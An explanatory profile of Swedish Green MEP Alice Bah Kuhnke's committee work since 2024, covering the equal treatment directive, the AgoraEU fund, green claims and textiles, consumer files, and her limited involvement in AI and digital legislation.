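Bah Kuhnke remains an MEP, and her term runs until 2029. She is probably still a vice-president of the Greens/EFA group, which lists her as one in a profile dated October 2025, but the group's leadership has changed since then.

Eickhout had announced on 20 May that he was leaving Parliament because he no longer had the energy for the work, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch co-chair of Greens/EFA group, Bas Eickhout, leaves European Parliament* (2026). In October the group elected Nicolae Ștefănuță, a Romanian, to succeed him, according to Nieuws.nl's *Roemeen opvolger Eickhout als covoorzitter Groenen EU-parlement* (2026). Reintke remained the other co-president. Both are to serve for the rest of the parliamentary term, according to Bonini's *Terry Reintke e Nicolae Ștefănuță rieletti co-presidenti del gruppo dei Verdi* (2026). It is unclear whether the group also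 held new elections for its vice-presidents that autumn.

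## What has she worked on in committee, and what is her record on consumer protection and AI?

Parliament's committees do the detailed work on EU laws, and Bah Kuhnke sits on three of them. Her profile on the Greens/EFA website lists her as a full member of LIBE (civil liberties, justice and home affairs). She is a substitute on IMCO (internal market and consumer protection) and FEMM (women's rights and gender equality). She also sat on LIBE and FEMM in her first term.

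As a substitute in IMCO, Bah Kuhnke can speak, propose amendments, take charge of a file and negotiate on consumer law, but she can vote only when a full member from her group is away.

When the Commission proposes a law, the committee responsible chooses a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's position. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur. The rapporteur and shadows work out compromises, and the committee votes on the result. The rapporteur then leads Parliament's side in talks with the Council, where the national governments meet. Other committees can send an opinion, which has its own rapporteur and shadows, but the committee in charge can ignore it.

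The table shows Bah Kuhnke's main files since 2024. Its sources are the European Parliament's *Declarations Alice KUHNKE*, which lists the conflict-of-interest forms she has signed, and MP of the Week, a website that republishes Parliament's data about its members.

| File | Her role | Committee | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment directive | Rapporteur | LIBE | September 2024 |
| AgoraEU | Co-rapporteur | LIBE | November 2025 |
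| Gender mainstreaming in Parliament | Rapporteur | FEMM | November 2025 |
| Green Claims Directive | Shadow rapporteur | IMCO | September 2024 |
| Frontex agreement with Serbia | Shadow rapporteur | LIBE | September 2024 |
| Enforcement of passenger rights | Shadow, opinion | IMCO | October 2024 |
| EU–UK trade agreement | Shadow, opinion | LIBE | December 2024 |
| Child sexual abuse directive | Shadow, opinion | FEMM | December 2024 |
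| Single market rules | Shadow rapporteur | IMCO | January 2025 |
| Global Europe, a fund for external aid | Shadow, opinion | FEMM | March 2026 |
| Technical rules for motor vehicles | Shadow rapporteur | IMCO | April 2026 |

The gender mainstreaming file, which her *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest* (2025) describes as an annual report, is about Parliament's own practices. Gender mainstreaming means considering how each policy affects women and men. Unlike the other two files she leads, the report cannot change the law.

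### The equal treatment directive

Bah Kuhnke was already Parliament's rapporteur on the equal treatment directive in her first term. The Commission had proposed it in July 2008.

EU law bans discrimination based on race or ethnic origin at work and in education, social protection, health care and the sale of goods and services, including housing. The general EU ban on discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation covers only employment and training. The directive would extend that ban to the other areas, so a landlord who turned away a tenant for being gay, for example, would be breaking EU law. Sweden and many other countries already forbid such discrimination under national law, so the directive would change less there than elsewhere.

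All 27 governments have to agree before the directive can become law. Some have objected to the possible cost, especially of making services accessible to disabled people, and some think the EU should leave education and social protection to its member countries. Germany has long opposed it. Supporters reply that it makes little sense for EU law to protect people from one kind of discrimination in a shop or a hospital but not from another.

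Parliament must also consent, but under this procedure it can only accept or reject the text the governments agree on. A rapporteur normally has influence through amendments, so on this file Bah Kuhnke can do little except try to persuade governments and keep the proposal alive.

In February 2025 the Commission said it planned to withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The week before, on 3 February, Bah Kuhnke had met two Polish organisations about it, the Polish Society of Discrimination Law and the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights. Poland was chairing the Council at the time. On 19 February, just after the announcement, she met six European organisations together, including groups for older people, disabled people and transgender people.

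She declared 11 meetings on the directive in 2025. The last was on 25 November with Germany's federal anti-discrimination agency, a sensible choice given Germany's part in the deadlock. The proposal was evidently still pending then. She declared no meetings on it in the next five months, and it is unclear whether the governments have moved closer to agreement.

### AgoraEU

Her largest file is AgoraEU, a proposed EU fund for culture, media, civil society and democratic values. The Commission presented it in July 2025 as part of its plans for the 2028–2034 EU budget. It would merge the Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values programme with Creative Europe.

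LIBE and CULT, the Committee on Culture and Education, share the file, so it has two rapporteurs. Bah Kuhnke leads for LIBE and Emma Rafowicz, a French Social Democrat, for CULT. According to ElectronLibre, Rafowicz took charge of the cultural questions while Bah Kuhnke worked on the defence of democracy and related subjects. Bah Kuhnke's share is the less obvious one for a former culture minister, but it fits her earlier work with civil society.

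They published their draft on 18 May 2026. Agence Europe's *AgoraEU* reported that its main aim was to specify how the programme would earmark its money. The Commission had proposed three strands: culture, media, and a third for democracy, equality and rights. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, the media strand covered both audiovisual work and news. Broad strands like these give the Commission more freedom to move money between purposes.

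The two rapporteurs presented the draft to their committees on 3 June. Agence Europe's *MFF 2028-2034* reported that the MEPs already disagreed, and it predicted intense negotiations. Public money for campaigning organisations was a likely point of conflict, since centre-right and far-right MEPs had criticised EU grants to these groups for much of 2025.

On 19 November 2026 the committees adopted their position by 64 votes to 17, with 2 abstentions. They asked for €10.72 billion, a quarter more than the €8.58 billion in the Commission's proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for €10.72bn cultural and journalism fund despite budget clash* (2026). They also replaced the three strands with five, each with a fixed share of the total:

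| Strand | Share | Amount, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, citizenship, equality, rights and values | 29.5% | 3.16 |
| Audiovisual works and video games | 25% | 2.68 |
| Culture | 21% | 2.25 |
| News and journalism | 13.5% | 1.45 |
| Daphne, against gender-based and domestic violence | 11% | 1.18 |

The last column applies each share to €10.72 billion. The democracy and Daphne strands, which seem closest to Bah Kuhnke's part of the work, together make up about 40 per cent.

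The democracy strand would include rapid help for civil society groups and human rights defenders under threat. The news strand would pay for investigative reporting, local newspapers and broadcasters, and protection for journalists. The committees moved Daphne out of the Commission's democracy strand to give it its own budget. They also want yearly public reports on spending and the power for Parliament to object to the Commission's work programmes.

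Parliament had already asked for the €10.72 billion total on 15 April, a month before the two rapporteurs published their draft, according to NEMO's *European Parliament proposes increased funding for AgoraEU*. The rapporteurs therefore probably had more influence over how to divide the money than how much to request. NEMO, a network of European museum organisations, had signed an open letter with more than 500 other organisations asking for a bigger budget.

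Bah Kuhnke declared 18 meetings on AgoraEU between 13 January and 9 April 2026. On 18 March she met 17 organisations together, many of them Swedish, including the scouts, Save the Children Sweden and the Church of Sweden, whose synod she once sat in. She met separately with Unizon, a Swedish association of shelters, to discuss women's shelters, a subject directly relevant to the Daphne strand.

She also met film producers, publishers, broadcasters and musicians' organisations. The European Civic Forum, a network of associations, and the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation, each took part in four of the 18 meetings. Most of the organisations she met could gain from the programme and so had a reason to want it larger, which is normal when an MEP works on a fund.

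At Sektor3, Bah Kuhnke told associations to prepare for losing their state grants. She is now trying to secure more public money for them at EU level, which is consistent with her earlier advice because associations that expect to lose state grants have good reason to want other funding.

The committees also voted, by 65 to 19, to open negotiations with the governments. Their text will serve as Parliament's position in those talks, according to *AgoraEU / Parlement européen* (Burnod, 2026). Parliament's rules allow this without a vote of all MEPs on the text, unless enough of them ask for one.

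The two sides start far apart. A proposal in the Council would cut the programme to about €6 billion, 30 per cent below the Commission's figure, according to Alliance4Europe's *AgoraEU 2028-2034* (2026). Alliance4Europe has an interest in the outcome because it campaigns against disinformation and wants the programme to fund more of that work. Bah Kuhnke and Rafowicz can defend their five strands in the talks, but they cannot settle the total, which depends on the EU's long-term budget. That budget needs the agreement of every government and Parliament's consent.

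### Green claims and textiles

Bah Kuhnke's main consumer file is the Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023. Companies would have to prove environmental claims such as "made from 30 per cent recycled plastic" with scientific evidence and have an independent verifier check them before using them in advertising.

Consumer and environmental groups support checks in advance because shoppers cannot test such claims themselves and honest companies lose out when competitors exaggerate. Opponents say the checks would cost too much, especially for small firms, and that some companies would stop mentioning real improvements to avoid them.

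She became shadow rapporteur in September 2024, six months after Parliament adopted its position, so she could mainly influence the negotiations with the governments, which began in early 2025. In December 2024 and March 2025 she met BEUC, the European consumer organisation, together with the European Environmental Bureau and the environmental law group ClientEarth. She also met the clothing company Patagonia and Business Region Göteborg, which promotes business in the Gothenburg area.

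The entries for these meetings list only the subject and participants. They suggest she was in close contact with supporters of strict rules, but it is unclear which changes she herself asked for.

In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting that the text under negotiation would cover some 30 million very small companies. The centre-right EPP had called for withdrawal a few days earlier, and the last planned round of talks did not take place. In February 2026 Bah Kuhnke, still acting as shadow rapporteur, met Ecolabelling Sweden to discuss ecodesign, ecolabels and greenwashing. It is unclear whether negotiations have resumed.

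In the meantime, a separate EU directive from 2024 protects shoppers by banning vague claims such as "environmentally friendly" when a company cannot back them up. Countries were due to apply it from 27 September 2026. The main novelty of the Green Claims Directive was its requirement that a verifier approve each claim beforehand, which the 2024 directive does not include.

Textiles come up more often in her meetings than any other kind of product. Thirteen of her declared meetings between September 2024 and April 2026 were about clothes or textiles. She met the Swedish retailers' association Svensk Handel, the waste company Sysav and people who deal in second-hand fashion, and had three meetings with Fédération de la Mode Circulaire, a French federation for circular fashion. She also met the clothing chain H&M to discuss corporate responsibility, human rights and waste.

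This continues an interest from her years at the fair-trade label Rättvisemärkt, and one of her first meetings on textiles this term was with the Fair Trade Advocacy Office. With both fair-trade labels and green claims, buyers have to trust information they cannot check themselves.

In September 2025 Parliament approved an EU law that makes producers pay for collecting, sorting and recycling used clothes. Bah Kuhnke's declared roles do not include that law, so her meetings on textiles are better evidence of interest in the subject than of influence over the law.

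### Her other consumer files

Her other consumer work is harder to judge. She was a shadow rapporteur for IMCO's opinion on a passenger rights proposal, but the transport committee led work on the law. The November 2023 proposal would strengthen enforcement of existing rights for air, rail, sea and bus passengers and clarify who must refund a passenger who bought a ticket through an agent.

In January 2025 Bah Kuhnke discussed it with BEUC, the European Passengers' Federation, the European Disability Forum and ECTAA, which represents travel agents. Consumer groups and agents have partly opposing interests, since an agent may have to refund a customer before the airline has returned the money. It is unclear which side she took on refunds. Either way, an IMCO opinion could only advise the transport committee.

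The report on single market rules was an own-initiative report, in which Parliament states its view without voting on a proposed law. It covered how to apply and simplify the EU's existing rules. She declared no meetings on it. In April 2026 she took on the motor vehicle file, a proposed law that would simplify technical requirements and testing procedures.

On 6 October 2025 she met Jävligt Gott, a Swedish vegan food brand, to talk about consumer rights. Two days later Parliament voted to reserve names such as "burger" for meat, which was probably the reason for the meeting.

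### AI and digital rules

AI does not seem to have been one of Bah Kuhnke's main subjects. Parliament passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, during her first term. MEPs debated it on 13 June 2023, adopted their position the next day and approved the final law on 13 March 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023).

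IMCO and LIBE handled the AI Act together. Kim van Sparrentak, from the Netherlands, and Sergey Lagodinsky, from Germany, negotiated for Greens/EFA. Their demands and the group's voting line are evidence of the group's policy, not of Bah Kuhnke's opinions, and the voting line does not bind her.

The same two committees took up the law again after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules, in November 2025. The part on AI took effect in July 2026. Bah Kuhnke sat on both committees this time, but the AI amendment is not among her declared files.

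Her declared meetings give a similar picture. She published 130 between July 2024 and May 2026, and AI appears in the subject of two:

- On 16 July 2024, the first day of the new Parliament, she discussed copyright, AI and digitalisation with the Society of Audiovisual Authors, which represents screenwriters and directors.
- On 7 April 2026 she discussed AI policy with the Swedish Artificial Intelligence Society, an association for researchers and others who work with AI.

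On 12 January 2026 she also met the Nordic media company Schibsted about the Digital Omnibus. AI may not have been the main topic, because the package also dealt with cookies and personal data, which matter a great deal to a company that sells advertising. A November 2024 meeting is listed only as "digital issues". None of these entries includes her views.

Her known speeches from this term are mostly about human rights and the rule of law. Parltrack's *6 Plenary speeches of Alice KUHNKE* covers September to December 2024, when she spoke twice about the war in Gaza and once each about the rule of law, Polish abortion law, an EU summit and the UN's work on women's rights. On 11 February 2026 she spoke about state violence in Minneapolis and repression in Iran, according to Parliament's page on her activities. These are only a few of her speeches in more than seven years as an MEP, so she may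 have spoken about AI on other occasions.

Her work on the child sexual abuse directive brought her closest to AI law. The Commission proposed the directive in February 2024 to update criminal law from 2011. Among other changes, it would make clear that AI-generated abuse images are a crime throughout the EU, even when they do not show a real child. A separate and much more disputed proposal, which opponents call "chat control", would make online services search for such material.

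LIBE was in charge of the directive, and Bah Kuhnke was a shadow rapporteur for an opinion on it, apparently FEMM's. She declared two meetings on it. The first, in February 2025, was with the Swedish sexual and reproductive health organisation RFSU and the European network of the International Planned Parenthood Federation, which works in the same field. The second, in March, was with Protect Children from Finland and Inte Din Hora from Sweden, which work against child sexual abuse. It is unclear whether she proposed anything on the AI provisions.

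Parliament adopted its position, including the AI provisions, in June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions, and then entered negotiations with the governments. In March 2026 Bah Kuhnke met the Swedish children's rights organisation ChildX and the European Child Sexual Abuse Legislation Advocacy Group, a coalition that wants online services to detect abuse material, to discuss the related subject of minors online.
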